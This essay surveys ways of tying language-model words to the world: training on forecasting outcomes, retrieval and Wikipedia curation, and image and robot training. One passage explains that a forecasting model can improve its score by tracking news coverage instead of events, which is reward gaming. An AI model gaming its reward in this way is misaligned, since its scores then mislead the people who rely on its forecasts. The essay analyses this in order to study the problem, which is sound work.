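In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions generated from news, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 293 later questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. The researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data. They have released the data and the trained model for others to check.

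The untrained model did barely better than always answering 50%. A model that starts this weak can improve its score without learning anything about particular events. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to each event in a group, and 60% of them happen. Its average Brier score is 0.33, and changing every forecast to 60% lowers that to 0.24, even though the model still can't tell which events will happen. If the calibration gap in *Future-as-Label* was about the same at every level of confidence, better calibration explains a little over half of the improvement, and the rest came from better distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. That second part is what matters for keeping words tied to events.

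Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the loss from missing relevant evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from misjudging the evidence it found. They trained a model to search for articles itself, using 1,028 events and usually several forecast dates for each. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test set and from 0.612 to 0.528 on the other. Scores run higher here than on yes-or-no questions because there can be more than two outcomes, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771 and 0.680. Ye and colleagues also swapped the evidence collected by different versions of the model and found that training had improved both the searching and the reporting.

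In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search, using 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as the crowd's probability estimates. The trained model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5 and ahead of three other leading models. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189. Training reduced calibration error by about a third, and by slightly more in a separate run without searching. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been caution rather than how to find out about events.

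Afifi and colleagues hid the market price during this training because models that can see it tend to copy it. A model rewarded for copying the price is deferring to traders, which is fine as long as the traders follow the events. But some traders are now models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If models set the prices and later models learn to copy them, the result could be another form of circular deference, though actual outcomes would still correct it.

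### Who decides what happened

The resolver is the process that decides whether the event happened, and so supplies y. In *Future-as-Label*, it was another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read news published after the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions it couldn't resolve with high confidence. They argue that because the resolver never saw the forecasts, its mistakes only add noise.

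This is only true if the mistakes are random. Suppose the resolver misses one in ten of the events that happened, because few outlets reported them, and never makes the opposite mistake. It will then say "yes" only 72% of the time for an event with a probability of 80%, and a forecast of 72% will get the best log score on average. A proper score rewards a model for giving the probability that the resolver will say "yes", even when that differs from the probability of the event. If the resolver tends to miss storms on thinly reported coasts, a model can improve its score by tracking news coverage as well as storms.

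*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of a language model to determine the outcome of each forecast question. Every day, the system collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. At 20:00, the model being trained receives questions about the next day, searches the web and gives its probabilities. At 20:30 the following evening, the program looks up the answers using rules written for each source, and the system updates the model. Language models write some of the background descriptions and screen out unsuitable questions.

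Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved over the eight days, with gains in most subjects. On a separate set of questions, some in other formats, the trained models sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

*Future-as-Label* and FutureWorld differ in how many language models come between the event and the label. *Future-as-Label* always has at least one, the resolver, and has more if models wrote any of the news the resolver read. FutureWorld can have none, as when a thermometer in Dallas measures the temperature, a website publishes it, and a rule extracts the number. A language model is involved in that case only if one helped to produce the page.

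But FutureWorld can use only questions whose answers appear where a rule can find them, usually within a day. On average, 35.65% of questions had no available answer at the scheduled time. The system drops these, so training favours events that websites report promptly. Developers may also be reluctant to connect stronger models to the web during training. OpenAI has stopped training its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks", according to reports quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

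### Laboratory results as feedback

In a laboratory, an instrument can replace the resolver. The clearest results so far come from protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. *Conditioning Protein Language Models Using High-Throughput Sequence-Fitness Data Collection* measured how well more than 100,000 variants of a type of enzyme carried out a reaction the enzyme doesn't perform in nature, then trained a model to prefer the better variants. In a laboratory test, the model's best design performed 16 times as well as the original enzyme and 3 times as well as the best variant in the training data.

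In *High throughput mapping of kinase-substrate interactions with protein language models and phospho-PCA*, researchers similarly improved a model's predictions by training it on new measurements of which proteins certain enzymes act on. The model could then predict enzyme-protein pairs on which it had previously done no better than chance.

Measurements are expensive, so developers often base the reward on a model's predictions of them. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* (Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains directly on experimental rankings and needs fewer measurements than competing methods. RomeroLab's *Reinforcement Learning from eXperimental Feedback (RLXF)* allows the reward to come from a second model that predicts the measurements. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI research,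 where testing each proposal would mean training a model. A language model predicts the results of the experiments, and its predictions determine the reward. Consistent errors in these predictions do the same harm as a verifier's bias.

Protein sequences are not words, so these successes don't show that measurements would help a model with a word like "elm". *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) comes closer by linking written instructions to the movements of xenobots, tiny constructs made of frog cells. Researchers gave each xenobot an electrical pulse and measured how it moved, then learned a mapping from the text of an instruction to the effect of different pulses. They also compared a language model's scores for the movements with independent measurements. Whether an instruction counts as followed depends on how a living xenobot moved, but each example requires an experiment.

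Many laboratory systems use measurements without training the language model on them. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, LLM-RDF, that uses the measured yield of one chemical reaction to choose the conditions for the next. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory agent that stores what it learns from pouring liquids and adjusting their acidity for reuse. The measurements affect what these systems do next but leave the model's parameters, and therefore its selection history, unchanged. *Virtual cells* similarly distinguishes experiments that test a model's predictions from experiments whose results update the model, and finds that complete loops of the second kind are still rare in simulations of cells.

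The company Periodic Labs wants to build such loops on a large scale. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* quotes its slogan, "nature is our RL [reinforcement learning] environment". In a launch statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company says its laboratories will also produce negative results, which scientists seldom publish. Those results could fill a gap in archives of published text.

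### Slow answers and few of them

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a solution takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Forecasts can also be slow to check. A model cannot be rewarded for forecasting next year's harvest until next year, and finding out whether a newly planted elm resists disease may take much longer. Developers can save time by using past events and hiding later information from the model, but if any of that information leaks, the model would be rewarded for already knowing the answer. Ye and colleagues guard against this by training only on events after their model's public release.

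Single outcomes are also very noisy, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Suppose one model forecasts 80% and another forecasts 70% for events whose true chance is 80%. The first model's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 256 independent questions. An average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms, so collecting that many questions at one per storm would take about 18 years. Asking several questions about each storm helps less than it seems to, because the answers all depend on the same path.

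Developers can't make up for a shortage of real events by repeating old questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used each question only once, because a model trained on the same question again can memorise the answer. They added 100,000 automatically generated questions to their original 10,000, but generating questions doesn't increase the number of real events, such as storms, that a model can forecast.

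It can also be hard to tell what happened even when the result is visible. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite a test of 13 programs that judge from images whether a robot completed its task. The best program's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.77, which corresponds to a sensitivity, d, of 0.54, well below the botanist's 0.8 in the earlier example.

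News is also a weaker source than a measuring instrument because models now write a large share of new web pages. If a model-written article puts the storm's landfall in the wrong town and other sites copy it, a resolver that reads only news may record the wrong outcome. The forecast would then be scored against another model's mistake, even though it was made before the event.

### How good forecasts have become

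In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. No AI had won it before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was already in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison on Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

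These results show that models can now forecast events about as well as skilled people, but they don't show that training on outcomes is the reason. Alexander explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides its research. Better general models and better searching could account for much of the progress.

### Which words outcomes can reach

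The outcome reward for a storm forecast can come from an excellent source, because a rule can score the forecast against the instruments' record of the storm's path without a language model. A forester could record which elms survive a disease and use the results as rewards. This method adds nothing for prime numbers, because a program can test a number immediately.

Outcomes also depend on what happened, but only on the part the question covers. "Did the storm reach Florida by Friday?" has the same answer for many different storm paths, so each answer supplies very little information. An instrument that measures wind speed or the height of a tree supplies more.

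Outcome rewards have an advantage over rewards based on stored answers, because a model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist yet. But it can still find shortcuts. If 70% of a set of questions about storms resolve to "no", a model that always gives "yes" a 30% chance gets a Brier score of 0.21 without knowing anything about storms. Training is more likely to strengthen internal states that track storms if the questions are varied and the model has to find evidence that distinguishes one case from another. Even then, it will mostly strengthen what is useful for many storms, such as how warm water affects them. This might help tie the words "storm" and "landfall" to the world, but it does much less for the name of a single storm in 2026, which appears in only a few questions.

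Forecasting questions best cover subjects with frequent, public and quickly settled outcomes, such as weather, prices, elections and sport. Few people ask them about elms, and most facts about elms, such as the shape of their leaves, are not future events that a model could forecast.

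## Retrieving from curated sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents and places them in the model's input before the model answers. The model can then answer a question about a storm's path using those documents, even if its training didn't cover the storm. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do company assistants that answer from a fixed set of files.

### From a question to a cited answer

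Suppose someone asks a chatbot where the 2026 storm came ashore. The model first writes a search query, such as the storm's name and "landfall". A search program then compares the query with short passages it has cut from web pages or other documents.

The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by how often it contains the words of the query, and gives rare words more weight. If n out of N passages contain a word, its weight is roughly ln(N/n). In a collection of a million passages, "storm" might appear in 50,000 and have a weight of 3.0, while the storm's name appears in 500 and has a weight of 7.6. Dense retrieval instead turns the query and each passage into vectors, q and d, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

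similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

This can match "came ashore" with "made landfall", although the two phrases share no words. Another program, sometimes a language model, may then reorder the best matches.

The system numbers the highest-ranked passages and puts them in the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to cite the passages by number. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, as usual, but the probability of each token also depends on the passages. The model's parameters stay the same. The model predicts citation numbers as tokens too, so it can cite a passage for a claim the passage doesn't contain.

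### Looking a word up and deferring to its author

Most obviously, retrieval gives a model current facts, such as the town where a storm came ashore. It can also connect a word to a source that people maintain, so that when a botanist corrects a page about elms, the model's next answer changes. Using retrieval during training can affect the model's parameters too. For example, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts strengthens whatever helped it find good evidence.

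A person who looks up an unfamiliar tree in an encyclopedia defers to the author, and through the author to botanists. A model that looks up the same name does something similar, because its answer depends on what the author wrote. But a model without some form of memory loses any correction once the page leaves its input, whereas Burge's patient remembered the one his doctor gave him.

Whether this counts as deference depends on the earlier dispute about intentions. If a user of a name only has to avoid departing from its earlier use, a model that follows the page meets the condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require more, but a model that quotes a page word for word might qualify, as Sita does when she repeats someone else's remark about a bat. It is harder to see how a model that merges five pages into a new paragraph could qualify.

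On the chain view, retrieval can make the chain very short, since the page may be by a forecaster who tracked the storm. But forecasters reuse names, so the best match in a search for a 2026 storm may be a page about a 2020 storm with the same name. Including a date in the query usually solves this. Without the date, the model may combine one storm's damage with the other's path.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

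Retrieval can also create a loop without any retraining. For example, someone asks a chatbot for the best video games and publishes the answer as an article, which the chatbot later retrieves when another person asks the same question. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse*, using 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most of the questions were comparisons of named things, such as restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest were open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding.

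Each simulation started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In every round, a model answered the question ten times using the current pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles. Druck and Smith fed these articles back in three ways. They replaced all the pages in every round, replaced one page per round, or added one article per round to a pool and used a search program to select ten passages from it.

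They counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named the same things, and an open question as collapsed when every pair of answers they sampled were paraphrases of each other. For the model that ChatGPT used at the time, the table shows the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before the model saw any of its own articles, and in the last round.

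| How the articles came back | Comparison questions (first / last round) | Open questions (first / last round) |
|---|---|---|
| All pages replaced | 3% / 88% | 30% / 91% |
| One page replaced per round | 3% / 88% | 21% / 95% |
| One article added to a searched pool | 2% / 77% | 32% / 75% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse, compared with about 8% that had already collapsed in the first round. In one experiment with the searched pool, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. In a control without self-written articles, Druck and Smith saw only the variation expected from random sampling, but they give no figures.

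Chance partly determined which entries survived, as it does when rare words disappear in retraining. Nine runs of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch ended with different lists. Even the game *Half-Life*, which was in all ten first-round answers to the question about video games, had dropped out by round ten.

Collapse also began early. After a single self-written article had replaced one of the original pages, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% after all the pages had been replaced. This is probably because the models cited their own articles far more often than other pages. In the round where the first such article appeared alongside the originals, the citation rate was 38.9% for self-written articles, 9.4% for other model-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones.

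Self-written articles also scored higher on most measures of quality, with GPT-5.2 as judge. Among pages with top marks for relevance, organisation and answering the question directly, the model still cited 38.2% of its own and 13.3% of the originals. After adjusting for eight quality scores, Druck and Smith found that self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being written by a model added nothing in itself. They suspect that models favour their own writing, but can't tell whether the content or the style is responsible. There may be a simpler explanation, because a self-written article summarises the earlier pages and so probably supports more of the points in a new answer than any one of them does. A five-point quality score may not fully capture this.

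Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, because answers to those should agree. Their study therefore shows that answers lost variety, not that they lost their connection to the world. Ten identical lists of video games still refer to those games and may be entirely true. The simulations also left out the new pages people would keep publishing, so they don't show that chatbots are collapsing in practice. Both researchers work for Graphite, the search-marketing firm behind one of the earlier estimates of model-written articles. The firm has a commercial interest in what AI systems cite. Druck and Smith have released their data.

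### Pages that outrank their sources

In the peer-reviewed paper *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the search company Naver, used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They then had a small language model write 20 articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten pages. They instructed the model to write like a search-marketing specialist and use distinctive keywords from the originals.

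When these articles made up 67% of the pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, whether keyword search or a language model did the ranking. They also received 87% of the citations with keyword search and 82% with the language model. Yet the accuracy of the answers hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with keyword search and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. Another model judged 67% of the articles correct, compared with 52% of the pages they came from.

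The 20 articles contained no observations beyond those in the ten original pages, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this. If the original pages shared a mistake, the articles could repeat it, with no independent source to correct them.

Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately altered names and numbers. When these made up 67% of the pages, keyword search still gave them 19% of the top ten places. The language model ranked almost none of them in the top ten. Even with keyword search, the answering model almost never cited the altered articles, and accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

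Keywords helped the articles in the main test, but some search programs may favour model-written text anyway. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), part of a line of research on this "source bias", reports that dense retrievers tend to rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, while keyword methods vary. One proposed explanation is that the retrievers favour predictable wording. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) instead attributes the bias to their training examples, in which superficial features of a passage help to predict whether people marked it as relevant. The retriever learns those features as a shortcut, and model-written text has them too.

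### What curation involves

Someone has to keep track of where a page's claims came from, because better ranking can't provide that information. Curation means choosing the sources, recording who wrote and checked them, dating each version, and tracing their claims back to an observation. Wikipedia is a good test of this procedure because it keeps a public history of every edit and requires that readers be able to find each claim in the cited source.

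Wikipedia's volunteers have never objected to automation itself. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), the first Wikipedia bot created articles from US census results, and programs generated more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. A bot that copies a town's population into a fixed sentence repeats what census workers counted, but a language model writing about the town may add things that nobody counted or saw.

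English Wikipedia's rules on language models have become stricter in stages. In August 2025, editors adopted a procedure for quickly deleting pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that apparently had no reasonable human review (404 Media, *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). Under a November 2025 guideline, editors were not supposed to use models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rule that replaced it in March 2026 also covers existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

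Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still lets editors use a model's suggestions to improve their own writing, provided the model adds no content. It also allows machine-assisted translation under separate rules. Translation is a risky exception because the translated article can cite the original's sources for claims that the model introduced. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports on a project whose paid translators were told to paste articles into chatbots.

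Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors remove another editor's contributions in bulk, without reviewing each one, if that editor has a history of using AI. Anyone can restore the text, but they must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it. A curator can then see which account is responsible for the text, which is more useful than a detector's estimate of whether AI wrote it.

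### How much gets through

Some model-written text still gets past these rules. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found that detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles in August 2024, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of about 1% on older articles. The nonprofit Wiki Education trains about a fifth of the English edition's new active editors. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026), it reported a similar share among new articles from its own programmes, where the detector Pangram had flagged 178 of 3,078.

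About half of the organisation's staff spent a month checking those 178 articles. They expected invented sources, but only 7% of the articles had any. More than two thirds cited real, seemingly relevant sources that did not contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. The claims could still be true, but readers could not confirm them from the citations.

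A citation can even lead to a real text about the wrong subject. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes a model-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real German and French texts, but the French one was about a different organism. On Evans's account, the beetle's name could come to refer to something else if such passages became the main source of information about it. To see the mistake, a reader has to open the French text rather than just check that it exists.

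Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a stricter check. When the AI-text detector Pangram flags a participant's text, staff remove it from live articles and ask for the passage in the source that supports each claim. The share of student contributions that Pangram flags has fallen to just above 10% since Wiki Education began warning participants in mid-2025. Some participants may have learned to avoid detection instead of writing the text themselves, and Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much model-written text Pangram misses.

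Human-written articles can also depend on model-written sources. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, reports that more than 30,000 references on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 news sites written largely by models. The technology publication Next had identified these among about 20,000 such sites in French. Truong (2026) announced in *IA et faux médias* that Wikimedia France and Next are working together on a tool to help remove such references, and that volunteers planned to clean up 31 of the sites in December.

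Retrieving from reputable kinds of sources makes AI-written text less likely but doesn't rule it out. Pew Research Center found far fewer signs of AI authorship on .edu and .gov domains than on .com. However, *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes two journal articles that passed review with a chatbot's phrases still in them, one of which included an apology for having no access to patient data.

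### Following citations to the end

Suppose a model writes on a gardening site that wych elms have smooth leaves, although the leaves are rough on top. A news site's model rewrites the page, and a Wikipedia editor adds the claim and cites the news site. A chatbot then retrieves and cites all three pages. A reader who follows the citations back from Wikipedia reaches the news site and then the gardening page, which cites no source. The chatbot's three citations therefore all depend on one page, which a model wrote without anyone examining a leaf.

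Counting citations greatly exaggerates the evidence in such a case. If three botanists independently examined the leaves, and each had a 1 in 10 chance of making the same mistake, the chance that all three would make it is 1 in 1,000. If two pages copy a third, the chance that all three are wrong is still 1 in 10. A curator should therefore trace each citation back to a source that relies on no other text, then count the separate sources and check whether each is an observation. For the leaves, a good source would be a botanist's dated description of a specimen that others can examine.

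Detectors can't replace this work. Druck and Smith point out that a journalist may ask a chatbot for a list of the best films, then write the article without further help. The content still comes from the model, even though the journalist wrote the article. A useful record therefore includes the source of each claim as well as who wrote the sentence.

Dates matter because sources change quickly. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises an event at which the organisation's technology chief said that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits so quickly that even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation. If a retrieval system records which version of a page it used, a curator can later find the answers that relied on a bad edit. Waiting a few days before using new edits gives volunteers time to remove bad ones, but it also delays news of current events,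 such as a storm.

### Looking up an elm, a prime and a storm

A retrieved page about the storm is an excellent source if it comes from a weather service that tracked the storm, and a poor one if it comes from a site where models rewrite one another's news. A page about elms is only as good as the observations its citations lead to. For checking whether a number is prime, a short program is better than a retrieved list because the program can test the number directly.

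A maintained page can be more sensitive than an archive, because its editors can add the latest spread of elm disease. But the search may lose some of that sensitivity. If a page about the storm has a d of 0.8, and the search returns a page about the wrong storm one time in ten, the answers have a d of about 0.72.

Selection is the main weakness, because putting a page in the input doesn't strengthen any state in the model. Millikan's theory may avoid this problem. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on, so even a pattern that no chameleon has shown before can have the function of matching a particular surface. Similarly, if training rewarded a model for reading reports accurately, a state it forms while reading about the storm might have the function of carrying information about that storm. That function would last only while the report stays in the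 input.

Retrieval has the widest coverage of any signal so far, including storm names that forecasters first used yesterday. But a model looks up only a few of the words it uses. When it reads a report about a new storm, it still relies on its training for "wind", "coast" and "landfall".

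## Training on images, sound and robot action

A report that a model retrieves contains only what somebody chose to write down. A photograph of an elm records the shape of every visible leaf, whether or not anyone noticed it. Developers therefore also train models on pictures, sound recordings and the movements of robots. This links the word "elm" to the tree without relying on written descriptions. Philosophers disagree about whether such a link is necessary for a word to refer to something, and whether it is enough.

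### Matching pictures with captions

The image model CLIP popularised a method known as contrastive training. Developers collect pictures with captions, then train one network to turn the pictures into vectors and another to do the same with the captions. For each picture in a batch, the model measures how similar its vector is to every caption's vector and converts the similarities into probabilities:

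P(caption | picture) = exp(s/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

Here s is the picture's similarity to a given caption, and the sum covers all captions in the batch. The temperature, τ, determines how much differences in similarity matter.

Suppose a photograph of an elm has a similarity of 0.9 to its own caption, "an elm in a park", and 0.3 to the only other caption, "a red car". At a temperature of 0.1, the right caption gets a probability of e⁹/(e⁹ + e³), or about 0.998, so the model has little left to learn from this pair. With 999 wrong captions at 0.3, the right one would get only 0.29, and training would move the photograph's vector towards its own caption and away from the others. Training also compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way.

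To build a chatbot that can answer questions about pictures, developers usually connect an image network to a language model that has already learned from text. The image network turns a picture into a series of vectors, which the language model receives alongside the vectors for words. The language model then learns to predict the right answer, much as it learned to predict other text. The same approach also works with sound recordings.

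When a model is trained on captioned photographs, the lopsided base of an elm leaf can affect the model's parameters even if no caption mentions it. But the word "elm" still comes from the caption, so someone must first identify the tree. If a photographer labels a beech as an elm, the model will be trained on that mistake.

Contrastive training also teaches only the distinctions that the batch requires. If one caption in 10,000 is about a beech, fewer than one in ten batches of 1,000 will include a beech. In the other batches, the model doesn't have to distinguish an elm from a beech, and often it only has to recognise a tree.

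### Whether reference needs eyes or hands

Harnad still thinks that text alone can't connect words to things. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he accepts that most words get their meaning through other words. But not all words can, for the same reason that nobody can learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. His research on dictionaries found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest. To ground a set like this directly, a learner must be able to recognise and manipulate the things the words stand for.

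Blind people know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them, but Harnad argues that they understand these descriptions through direct experience of other things, which a language model lacks. He thinks a language model might meet his requirement if it were also an autonomous robot that could do roughly what people can do in the world. A model that only matches photographs with captions meets at most half of the requirement, because it can't manipulate anything.

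Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a text-only model fine-tuned for accuracy can refer to things in the world, so they don't consider images or a body necessary. To argue that these wouldn't be sufficient either, they imagine a device that records everything a person senses and every movement they make. A model learns from many such recordings to predict what comes next. It would connect the word "elm" with the look and feel of bark, but it would have learned only to continue recordings, as a language model learns to continue text. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but consider this a difference of degree.

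They apply the same reasoning to real image models. CLIP can succeed in training by matching patterns of pixels to patterns of words, and nothing in the training requires its states to represent more than that. They therefore think CLIP is less likely to refer to things in the world than a text-only chatbot fine-tuned for accuracy.

This contrast seems too sharp. If people wrote the captions accurately, CLIP's success in matching a photograph to its caption depends partly on what was in front of the camera. A judge who rates a chatbot's answer about elms may only be remembering something they read. Although judges are told to reward true answers and caption writers may mention whatever interests them, training on accurate captions could still select for internal states that track trees.

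Their argument about robots is more convincing. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions, and separate programs control the robot's movements. The developers didn't retrain the language model on whether the robot succeeded. If the robot drops a cup, nothing changes in the model that produced the word "cup", so attaching the model to a robot adds nothing to what its words refer to.

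Other robot models learn to produce the movements themselves. Developers made RT-2 and OpenVLA by taking models already trained on text or images and training them to turn camera images and instructions into actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this could strengthen reference, because training favours internal states that carry information about what matters for handling objects. In a 2026 blog post, they extend the point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn jointly from images, language, readings of the robot's own position, recorded movements and task descriptions. On their account, at least some of these systems' internal states survive training because they help the robot bring about a particular result.

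Whether that is true depends on how developers measure success. If a model only learns to imitate recorded movements, the error is the difference between its movement and the recorded one, regardless of where the cup ends up. Such a model is close to the imaginary one that continues recordings. A reward for getting the cup onto the shelf fits the argument much better, since it depends on the cup's final position. The blog post doesn't distinguish these two kinds of training, and it cites no experiment on whether either one changes what the robot's words refer to.

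### What pictures change about the use of words

If perception supplies something that text lacks, training on images might change how a model uses words even when its input contains no pictures. Models can already learn a surprising amount about colours and places from text, as two studies described by Coelho Mollo and Millière show. In one, Patel and Pavlick showed the language model GPT-3 some colour names with the numbers computers use for those colours, and GPT-3 then did well at giving the numbers for other colour names. In the other, researchers could estimate the coordinates of cities from language models' internal states with better than chance accuracy, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models.

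Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on sensory features, and least close on movement features. According to a summary by Hong Kong Polytechnic University, GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images, resembled people more closely than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so images may not be the reason.

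A fairer comparison uses the same language model before and after image training. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested seven such pairs in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They turned 1,342 annotated pictures into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions that depended on facts such as that a dog is an animal. A model earned credit only if it also correctly answered four versions of the question about other things. The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, even though the test contained no pictures.

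Yet the two models in most pairs did about equally well when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal. The models in each pair also arranged words internally in nearly the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helped the models use what they knew about categories but hardly changed that knowledge.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, found that image training did not help models on a task that seems to call for visualisation. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in shuffled order, and had models count each shape. Image-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral did well when given the drawing, but no better than the text-only versions when given only the program. Simple classifiers also recovered no more information about the shapes from the image-trained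 models' internal states than from those of the text-only models.

Singh and colleagues then trained a model, given only the program, to produce the internal states it would have had with the drawing. Its counting from text improved, although this training included no counting questions or answers. Pictures can therefore help a model with text, but ordinary image training may do little to make the model use them that way, so a chatbot trained on thousands of pictures of elms may still write about elms mostly from what it has read.

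### Whether text and image models converge

Training on pictures would matter less if models that learn only from text formed the same representation of the world. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They measured this convergence using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, an image model finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the picture's own. The score is the share of matching pairs that appear on both lists. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis and reports that the structure shared by image and language models also matches human judgments.

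In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Longer vectors raise certain scores by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs of layers that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which picture went with which caption and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in how the models arranged items overall disappeared. Items still tended to have similar neighbours in different models, but the distances between them no longer matched.

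*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 items, there may be only one other car, so it is the nearest neighbour of a car photograph in both the image model and the language model. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items, the overlap between the two kinds of model's nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. Recent language models also matched image models less well than the earlier trend predicted. In a smaller test with sound, stronger language models matched an audio model no better than weaker ones did.

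Models can score as highly similar without having learned about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that untrained ones were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), presumably because they share a design. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement to the measures. Overlap between neighbours is evidence of a much weaker kind of agreement than the very strong kind the hypothesis proposes.

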